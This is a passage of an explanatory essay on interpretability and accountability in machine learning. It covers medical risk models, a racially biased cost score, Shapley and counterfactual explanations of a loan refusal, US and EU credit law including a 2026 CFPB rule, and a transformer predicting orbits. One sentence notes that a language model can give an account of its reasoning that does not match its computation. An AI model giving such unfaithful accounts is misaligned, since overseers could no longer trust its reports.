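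Testing the models on more records could not expose the problem either, because those records also came from inpatients. Ambrosino and colleagues counted a low-risk prediction as wrong only if the patient died in hospital. If a patient with asthma survived because of intensive care, a low-risk prediction therefore counted as correct.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the best decisions depend on the causal effect of the intervention. In the invented example, suppose intensive care would reduce deaths among patients without asthma from 5% to 4%. It would then save one in a hundred of them, compared with eight in a hundred patients with asthma. A hospital that ranked patients by predicted risk would put those with asthma last in line for a bed, although ranking by the effect of treatment would put them first.

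One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome separately under each treatment. Cooper and colleagues planned something similar, using newer records that included people treated at home. But these predictions, like the calculation for the shop's prices, can mislead if the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### What a readable model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a model designed to be readable. It assigns points to each finding from a curve that a doctor can inspect, adds points for ten pairs of findings, and converts the total into a probability of death. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model would give a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression,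 so on these data doctors did not have to make Breiman's choice between accuracy and interpretability.

The new model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Its curves showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease. It suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody noticed because the rule-based system, which had exposed the dangerous asthma pattern, had no rules about them.

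The asthma problem appeared even in a one-line rule, so complexity did not create it, but complexity did make it harder to find in the neural network. Anyone with the network could still have found it with a counterfactual test, by changing a patient's asthma entry from yes to no, reducing the count of other diseases by one to match, and checking whether the predicted risk went up. With only 46 findings, the researchers could have tested each one, though not every combination.

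Somebody still has to recognise that a result is strange. Any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but other patterns are harder to judge. The readable model's risk curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or may be an artefact of the model. The curves don't show which explanations are right, and they would change if the researchers retrained the model with a different set of findings.

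Repairing the model also requires knowledge from outside the data. Deleting the asthma term would give a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient without it. In the invented example, that might be perhaps 5%, although the asthma patient's risk without intensive care is 10%. Doctors can redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the records do not show by how much. The repaired model would probably score worse on the test records, which contain the original pattern. Molnar and colleagues describe this conflict between predictive performance and causality. A hospital that only wants to forecast deaths under its existing practice would do better to keep the original asthma term.

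### Models that change what they predict

Monitoring a model after deployment would catch the asthma error, but too late for some patients. In the invented example, staff would see that 10% of patients with asthma were dying when the model had predicted 2%. If they retrained the model on the new records, it would rate asthma as a high risk and the hospital would resume intensive care. Deaths would fall, and after the next retraining the model would rate asthma as a low risk again.

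Some harmful models do not produce even this warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

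A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates why the model still looks good. Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. When the second group no longer receives it, their survival falls to 20%. The gap between the groups has doubled, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. A hospital that judged the new policy by this measure would consider it a success.

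van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered calibration, which means that predicted risks match the observed rates. They proved that, in the setting they studied, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. If the same predictions are still correct after doctors have changed whom they treat, the change has made no difference to the outcomes.

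Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The proofs and simulations show that accurate models can do hidden harm, but not how often hospitals use such models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes another hypothetical case, about a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses the machine to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, that group may include people who have had stem-cell transplants. Fewer of them may then survive because they cannot have the treatment. Later improvements in the technology might have helped them, but the hospital would have no records to show it.

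*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This requires hospitals to record when a prediction affected a decision. The weighting would not have helped with the asthma data, because doctors' judgement had shaped those outcomes without a model.

### A cost score used to find need

Large American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose whom to enrol. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

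The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what it was trained to predict. They could also link the scores to patients' later health records and costs. Their main sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile, and it asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

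Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, so nobody could have found the disparity by changing a patient's race and rerunning it. The disparity came from the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which here was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a score that predicts costs accurately will understate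 how sick they are. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

To measure how this gap affected the programme, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not measure actual enrolment. A hospital should also expect a smaller increase from a better score, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a score can only estimate in advance.

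Enrolment also did not depend on the score alone. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between the use of a model, the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient actually gets, and warns that a clinician who acts as a model recommends may have reached the same decision without it. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, human review did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have raised it to 26.9%.

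### Choosing a label means choosing a goal

The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could direct help to the right patients, but its objective was to predict costs as accurately as possible. Both were explicit, and the trained system did what its objective required, unlike systems whose learned goals differ from their objectives. The mistake was to treat predicting costs as if it were the same as predicting health needs.

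There were good reasons for choosing cost. Insurance claims record it precisely, sick people generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

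To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. For the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's score, the table shows their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and the percentage who were Black.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
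|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but the differences in performance were modest. The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Since only the label changed, complexity cannot explain this increase. A five-line formula that predicted costs accurately for both groups would have had the same fault as the commercial algorithm.

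The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced only the model's label, using an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The programme is meant to enrol the people who would benefit most, and even a perfect measure of health would not fully identify them. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that who would benefit most is a causal question, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. The original score therefore used need as a substitute for benefit, and then cost as a substitute for need. The new label addresses the second substitution. The first resembles the assumption in the pneumonia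 study, because some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments while some healthier ones may gain a lot.

### Kroll's reply

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build systems for particular purposes and decide that they are good enough to use. Investigators can therefore understand a system through its design, by asking who set its requirements, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll attributes any remaining opacity to how a system's controllers chose to build it or how much power they have over outsiders. He considers it malpractice to deploy an inadequate system without enough testing.

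This account fits the cost score well. Somebody chose the label when others were available, and nobody needed to trace the calculation to see that cost differs from health. But specialists knew that these tools predicted cost and considered that reasonable. The harm became clear only when researchers compared the scores with medical records, which is Kroll's second route. They could do this because they had access that owners of commercial algorithms seldom grant, which supports his point about power.

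The asthma pattern fits less well, because nobody chose it and no design document could have listed it. The designers had designed the models to predict death, which was the outcome they cared about. The researchers had written down their assumption that patients who did well in hospital would also do well at home, so examining the design would have revealed that assumption, but not for which patients it would be wrong.

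Kroll's second route would also have failed if investigators had used only the existing records, because the predictions matched the outcomes. He writes that careful validation matters much more than detailed explanations of a system's mechanism. In the pneumonia project, however, validation on more inpatients made the dangerous models look accurate, and researchers found the danger by reading the rules.

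Kroll can reply that this was the wrong kind of validation. He warns that relationships in data may be by-products of the setting, and says that understanding a system may require experiments or new data. Cooper and colleagues proposed an experiment that would give a randomly chosen group of clinicians access to the model and compare them with clinicians without it. This would measure how using the model affects patients, but it could miss harm to a small group if researchers reported only the average effect. If 5% of patients had asthma and their death rate rose from 2% to 10%, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, and better decisions about other patients could offset that increase.

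Kroll is more convincing about responsibility than about understanding. A hospital that sent patients home based on the asthma rule could not excuse itself by saying that nobody wrote the rule, because it would have chosen to act on predictions from inpatient data without checking them. The researchers in the 1990s met his standard by not using the neural networks on patients, even though they could not list everything wrong with them.

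## A refused loan: giving reasons and proving intent

The researchers who examined the hospital scores had thousands of records, so they could judge each model as a whole. A refused borrower has only one decision and wants to know the reason. Lucie, the mortgage applicant whom a neural network scored at 550, saw the entire calculation but learned nothing from it. Two methods could give her a shorter answer. Feature attribution divides the shortfall in her score among the items in her file, and counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the file that would have got her the loan.

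### Dividing up a low score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical applicant scores 650 and that the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. Lucie's file differs from the typical one in two ways: her income is lower, and she has made some late card payments. The bank can run the network on files that combine her details with the typical applicant's. With Lucie's income and a typical payment record, the score is 620. With her payment record and a typical income, it is 610. With her own income and payment record, it is 550.

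The number of points she lost because of her income depends on the order in which the bank changes the inputs. If it changes income first, the score drops by 30, from 650 to 620. If it changes the payment record first and income second, income accounts for a drop of 60, from 610 to 550. The order matters because the network subtracts more for the two items together than the sum of what it subtracts for each alone.

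A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised its use on machine-learning models. Lucie's income gets 45 points, the average of 30 and 60, and her late payments get 55, the average of 40 and 70. These add up to the full 100-point gap between her and the typical applicant.

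For any number of features n, the share of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have the applicant's values, and the fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a feature that never makes a difference gets a share of zero.

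With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, and Lucie's file has about 100,000 inputs. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Complexity is an obstacle here, but the answer can still be approximated. A deeper difficulty arises even with two features.

### One model, two divisions of the credit

The model f(x) = x₁ outputs its first input unchanged. Here x₁ is an applicant's income according to her employer and x₂ is her income according to the tax office, both on a scale where the average is 0. The two figures are always equal in the records. Both are 1 for this applicant, so the model outputs 1, and one point of credit for that output has to be divided between the two inputs.

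Calculating v(S) requires choosing values for the features outside S. *Interventional* Shapley values draw them from the whole population. *Conditional* Shapley values draw them only from people who match the applicant on the known features. Both methods give a v of 0 when neither figure is known and 1 when x₁ is known. They give different values for v({2}), the expected output when only the tax figure is known. The interventional method draws x₁ from the whole population and gives 0. The conditional method draws it from people whose tax figure is 1, whose x₁ is therefore also 1, and gives 1.

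| Method | v({2}) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ |

The interventional answer correctly describes the program, which never uses the tax figure. But to compute it, the method has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high tax figure with a low employer's figure. Molnar and colleagues warned about this risk with correlated inputs. The conditional answer correctly reflects that knowing the tax figure is as good as knowing the employer's, but it gives half the credit to an input the model doesn't use. A lender that had removed sex from its model could find that sex still received a share of the credit.

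Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They favour the interventional version for a borrower who wants to change a lender's decision, because advice to change an input that the model ignores would be useless.

### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a different kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They would tell a refused applicant about a small change to her file that would have led to approval. A computer can search for one by looking for the altered file x′ that minimises:

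λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output she wants and d measures how far the altered file is from her real one. The search increases the weight λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues scale the change in each feature by how much that feature varies among applicants, so that a thousand pounds of income can be compared with one late payment.

Lucie's refusal has at least two counterfactual explanations. With a typical income she would have scored 610, and with a typical payment record 620, so either change would have got her the loan. Both explanations are exact, and neither requires anyone to follow the calculation through ten layers. But if the bank sends her only one, its choice can affect what she does next. If it mentions her income, she may look for a better-paid job, whereas if it mentions payments she missed in her early twenties, she can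 only wait for them to drop off her record. The distance measure determines which explanation the computer finds first, but it doesn't reflect which changes she can make.

### Identical predictions, different reasons

Suppose a second bank uses the model f(x) = x₂. It makes the same prediction as f(x) = x₁ on every file in the records, so no test on those records could favour either model. Interventional Shapley values attribute the whole score to the employer's figure for one model and to the tax figure for the other. Counterfactual explanations differ in the same way. Conditional Shapley values split the score equally between the two figures for both models, but only because these values do not depend on which input a model uses.

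Several models can predict equally well but work differently inside, which researchers call model multiplicity. It is Breiman's Rashomon effect applied to the reasons one person receives. Training a network usually starts from random weights, so if Lucie's bank retrained its network on the same data, the bank might refuse her again and truthfully give a different reason.

Neither model is complex, and each explanation is accurate for its own model. Which model a bank ought to use cannot be determined from the records, but the choice matters to anyone whose two figures differ. If a clerk at the tax office mistypes an applicant's income, the second bank will refuse her and the first will not.

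### A better score without a better risk

Shapley values and counterfactual explanations describe the model f. They don't show P(default | do(x)), the applicant's real risk of default if she changed something in her life.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of borrowers with late card payments default, compared with 4% of other borrowers, and that unstable jobs cause both the late payments and the defaults. This is confounding, as in the asthma example. An applicant who sets up automatic card payments will improve her score, but her job is no more secure, and her risk may still be 12%. Similarly, if the network lowers Lucie's score because she follows fans of French film on Twitter, she can raise it by unfollowing them without becoming more likely to repay. A pay rise might both raise her score and lower her risk, but the explanations would look the same in all three cases.

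Lenders can use late payments to forecast default as long as borrowers do not change their behavior in response. Once explanations tell applicants what to change, some will change it without becoming safer borrowers, and the forecasts will get worse. Lenders therefore have a reason to keep explanations vague, though a weaker one when the feature itself affects repayment.

### What a lender must tell an applicant

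In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two comparisons may produce different lists. Either is simple on a paper scorecard, where each factor has its own points. In a neural network the factors interact, so the lender first needs a method such as Shapley values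 to assign points to them.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had not lived at her address long enough. An American notice is therefore a brief feature attribution. Lucie would learn whether her income, her late payments or her taste in films had mattered most, but not what her score would have been with a higher income.

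European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information, or at least an adequate reason why it could not. According to the CJEU's press release, the court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked what the company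 had to do in practice.

The judges held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

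This comes close to a ruling against Lucie's bank, whose staff showed her every step but never changed an entry in her file and reran the model. Complexity is no excuse, since a company can rerun a model even if it can't follow how the model works. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

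The words "actually applied" seem to rule out merely plausible explanations. If so, interventional Shapley values fit the judgment better than conditional ones, which can assign importance to an input that the company never used. But the judges did not require the factors in a credit score to be causes of default, so CK can find out what lowered her score and still not know whether it was a good reason to refuse her a phone.

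### Unequal results without a motive

A lender can give an applicant accurate reasons for refusing a loan and still discriminate. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that mentions no such characteristic harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

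Suppose Lucie lives in the United States, the network lowers the scores of people who follow French film fans, and most of these people are of French origin. The network has no field for national origin, but the film data is what discrimination law calls a proxy, a neutral-looking input that stands in for a protected characteristic.

Until 2026, Regulation B allowed an "effects test" in such cases. An applicant could show that the practice had a disproportionately negative impact on people of French origin. The lender could respond that the practice met a legitimate business need, but this defence failed if other means would reasonably meet the need just as well with less disparity. Nobody had to prove a motive or explain the network, because the evidence was the outcomes.

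Although model multiplicity makes the reasons given to individuals arbitrary, it helps the applicant here because it gives lenders room to treat groups more equally. If many models predict default equally well, some will probably produce smaller disparities than the one the lender chose. For example, if the lender's model refuses 30% of applicants of French origin and an equally accurate one refuses 20%, the lender can hardly argue that its business needs the higher refusal rate.

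A claim of disparate treatment is much harder to make. Shapley values might show that the film data lowered Lucie's score, but not why the bank supplied it. If the bank gave the network 100,000 inputs and let training determine how to use them, there may be no discriminatory purpose to find. Bathaee called this obstacle gatekeeping intent.

If the bank later learned about the disparity and kept using the network, that would be evidence of intent, but it might not be enough to prove it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A bank that keeps the network because it is profitable can argue that it acts in spite of the harm.

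### The end of the effects test for credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule of 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule itself, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. The rule does not amend the section that requires lenders to give reasons.

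About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged. Much of the dispute concerns the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to the consequences of actions as well as the motives behind them, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and that phrase refers to a consequence. The CFPB argues that ECOA contains no such language.

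Opponents reply that *Inclusive Communities* also applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no such language and covers property transactions, including loans. The CFPB answers that the section's exemption for appraisers would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

Opponents also point out that ECOA tells courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB, which counts recklessness as a form of intent, replies that the provision may refer to degrees of intent. It could have replied more simply that the Act also requires lenders to send notices, and a lender can forget to send one, so unintentional violations exist even if disparate impact is lawful.

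The opponents' strongest evidence is a Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act. It said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives, and it cited the employment case that established disparate impact. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, relied on this history when it adopted the effects test in 1977. The CFPB does not deny that the report supports the test, but maintains that a committee's report cannot make up for what is missing from the statute. Only a few appeals courts have considered the question. Two assumed without deciding that the Act covers disparate impact, and two found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

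Opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that the effects test could burden the developers and users of AI models that might expand access to credit. It also feared that lenders would adjust their policies by race to avoid liability, which it regards as constitutionally suspect. Opponents objected that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this. The CFPB's position is that Congress chose the loss of protection against unintended disparities, and that policy arguments cannot override that choice.

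The rule makes Lucie's opaque network harder to challenge, although the network is unchanged. She could have relied on a count of refusals under the effects test, but the rule requires evidence of someone's intention, which a network trained on 100,000 inputs is unlikely to provide. The fourth line of the general argument, that judging a decision requires knowing causes, goals and intentions, was mistaken about credit discrimination under the old regulation but is closer to the truth under the new one.

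The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, so Lucie could use it to challenge a refused mortgage, but not a refused credit card. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the law will no longer require banks to test their algorithms for accidental bias. But some of the CFPB's supporters in the industry expect lenders to keep checking for disparities because of these other laws.

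The CFPB also accepts that courts have the final word on what a statute means, and opponents of the rule have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the agency did not follow the required procedures (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in either case.

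### A rejected job applicant

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, shows how much it matters which kind of discrimination a claimant has to prove. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

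On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's request to dismiss the case. She rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. She accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because he alleged that they had delegated candidate screening to it. She allowed his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability to proceed, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant to discriminate.

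At this stage Mobley did not have to explain how the software worked. Judge Lin considered it enough that a qualified applicant had been rejected so many times, by so many employers, and that the applications had the software in common. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates.

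If the CFPB's reading of ECOA applied to hiring, Mobley would have been left with only the kind of claim that failed. It does not apply, because the employment laws contain the kind of language that the CFPB finds missing from ECOA. They forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee because of race or age. Given this difference in wording, a job applicant and a loan applicant rejected by similar software can have very different prospects in court.

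### Which explanation justifies a refusal

A lawful notice may still fail to justify the decision, and philosophers disagree about what is missing. DeDeo's *Wrong Side of the Tracks* argues that ethical debate relies on causal claims, so algorithms that predict well without an account of causes endanger democratic decision-making. Suppose people from one district default more often. The correlation is the same whether they borrow carelessly or lenders have long denied the district affordable credit, but the fairness of charging them more may depend on which is true.

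DeDeo also offers a mathematical remedy. He makes the smallest change to the predictions, as measured by information theory, that leaves them statistically independent of the protected characteristic. He considers this at best a short-term measure, because it removes every correlation with the characteristic, whatever produced it. In the long term he wants interpretable algorithms that refer to causal mechanisms. The CFPB's constitutional objection would also apply to the mathematical remedy, since it adjusts outcomes according to a protected characteristic.

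His demand is too strong as a condition for every forecast. An insurer that predicts storms from air pressure does not have to give anyone a causal theory. The demand is more persuasive for lending, where a refusal harms the applicant and the lender has to justify that harm. Even then, the lender could be right about the cause and the refusal might still be unjust, for example if past discrimination had left the applicant less able to repay.

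Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who exercise power over others must be able to show the wider political community that they do so legitimately and with proper authority. On this view, an accurate private letter to Lucie is not enough. A bank could send a truthful counterfactual explanation to each of ten thousand refused applicants without any of them noticing that most of those refused were of French origin. The public needs to know how the bank chose its model, what it tested and who can overrule a decision, but does not need to trace the network's calculation.

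Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) defends simple explanations against the objection that they leave out how a network really computes. People normally justify their actions by giving reasons, such as what they believed and wanted, not by describing their neurons. In Dennett's terms, they take the intentional stance. If "she had missed several payments" is an acceptable reason from a loan officer, Zerilli would not require a lender that uses a network to describe its 150,000 connections as well.

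DeDeo is right that more detail is not always a better justification, as Lucie discovered. But a simple reason still has to be connected to the decision. A language model can give a sensible account of its reasoning that does not match its computation, and a bank could likewise pick the most respectable of several reasons. The bank can check its reason by clearing the late payments from Lucie's file and rerunning the network. If the network still refuses her, the late payments were not enough on their own to explain the refusal. If it approves her, the reason passes the test, and nobody has to describe the network's layers. DeDeo could still ask whether late payments are a good reason to expect default.

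### Machines and loan officers

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) asks whether critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people, and argues that these critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often do not know what influenced them, and may sincerely give a reason that played no part. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers about 5,000 invented applications and found that those with typically White names received about 50% more replies than equivalent ones with typically Black names. Few of those employers would have given the name as their reason.

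*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard, stricter for algorithms than for people, in at least some situations. Two practical differences support this for credit. A loan officer decides hundreds of cases and her colleagues may decide differently, whereas one faulty model can refuse the same people at every branch. The stricter standard is also easier for a model to meet, because a bank can rerun a network thousands of times in an afternoon, while a loan officer can't forget an applicant and judge her again with a different income.

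Investigators get around this with human lenders by sending matched pairs of applicants who differ in one characteristic. Opponents of the 2026 rule cited a study of this kind on small-business loans, which the CFPB had published in 2024. The CFPB replied that the study was a pilot and that it had warned in its report against generalising from the results. A bank testing its own network doesn't have the problem of small samples. But, as with the hospital cost score, there may be no field for race to change, and changing one proxy at a time can miss the others.

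The complaint about a double standard fits European law better than American law. The right that CK relied on applies only to automated decisions, while Regulation B requires specific reasons whether a person or a program refused the loan. On discrimination, Regulation B treats scoring systems as less risky than human discretion. Its commentary describes credit scoring systems as generally treating applicants "objectively" and places the risk of disparate treatment in cases where a person adds discretion to the score. The same comment also included a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could still fail the effects test, until the 2026 rule deleted it.

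## A network that predicts planetary orbits without the law of gravity

A bank can rerun its network to find out what lowered Lucie's score, but nobody knows all the causes of default, so nobody can check whether the network has learned them. Planetary motion makes a better test because physicists know its cause. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force:

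F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns Newton's law of gravity.

### Ten million solar systems

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, and the network treated every bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words.

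The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. The network succeeded by Breiman's standard of predictive accuracy.

To find out what else the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. A few data points are compatible with endless functions, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those functions rather than others. The probe starts from a candidate world model, in this case Newton's, which describes a solar system's state by its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented 100 small data sets in which the output depended only on the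 state. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a separate copy of the network on each data set and applied the copies to new orbits.

The probe measures whether orbits in similar states get similar outputs across the copies, and compares the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. It does not measure accuracy, because the invented outputs have no single right answer beyond the examples. The orbit network did badly, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

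Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict forces, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple functions for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

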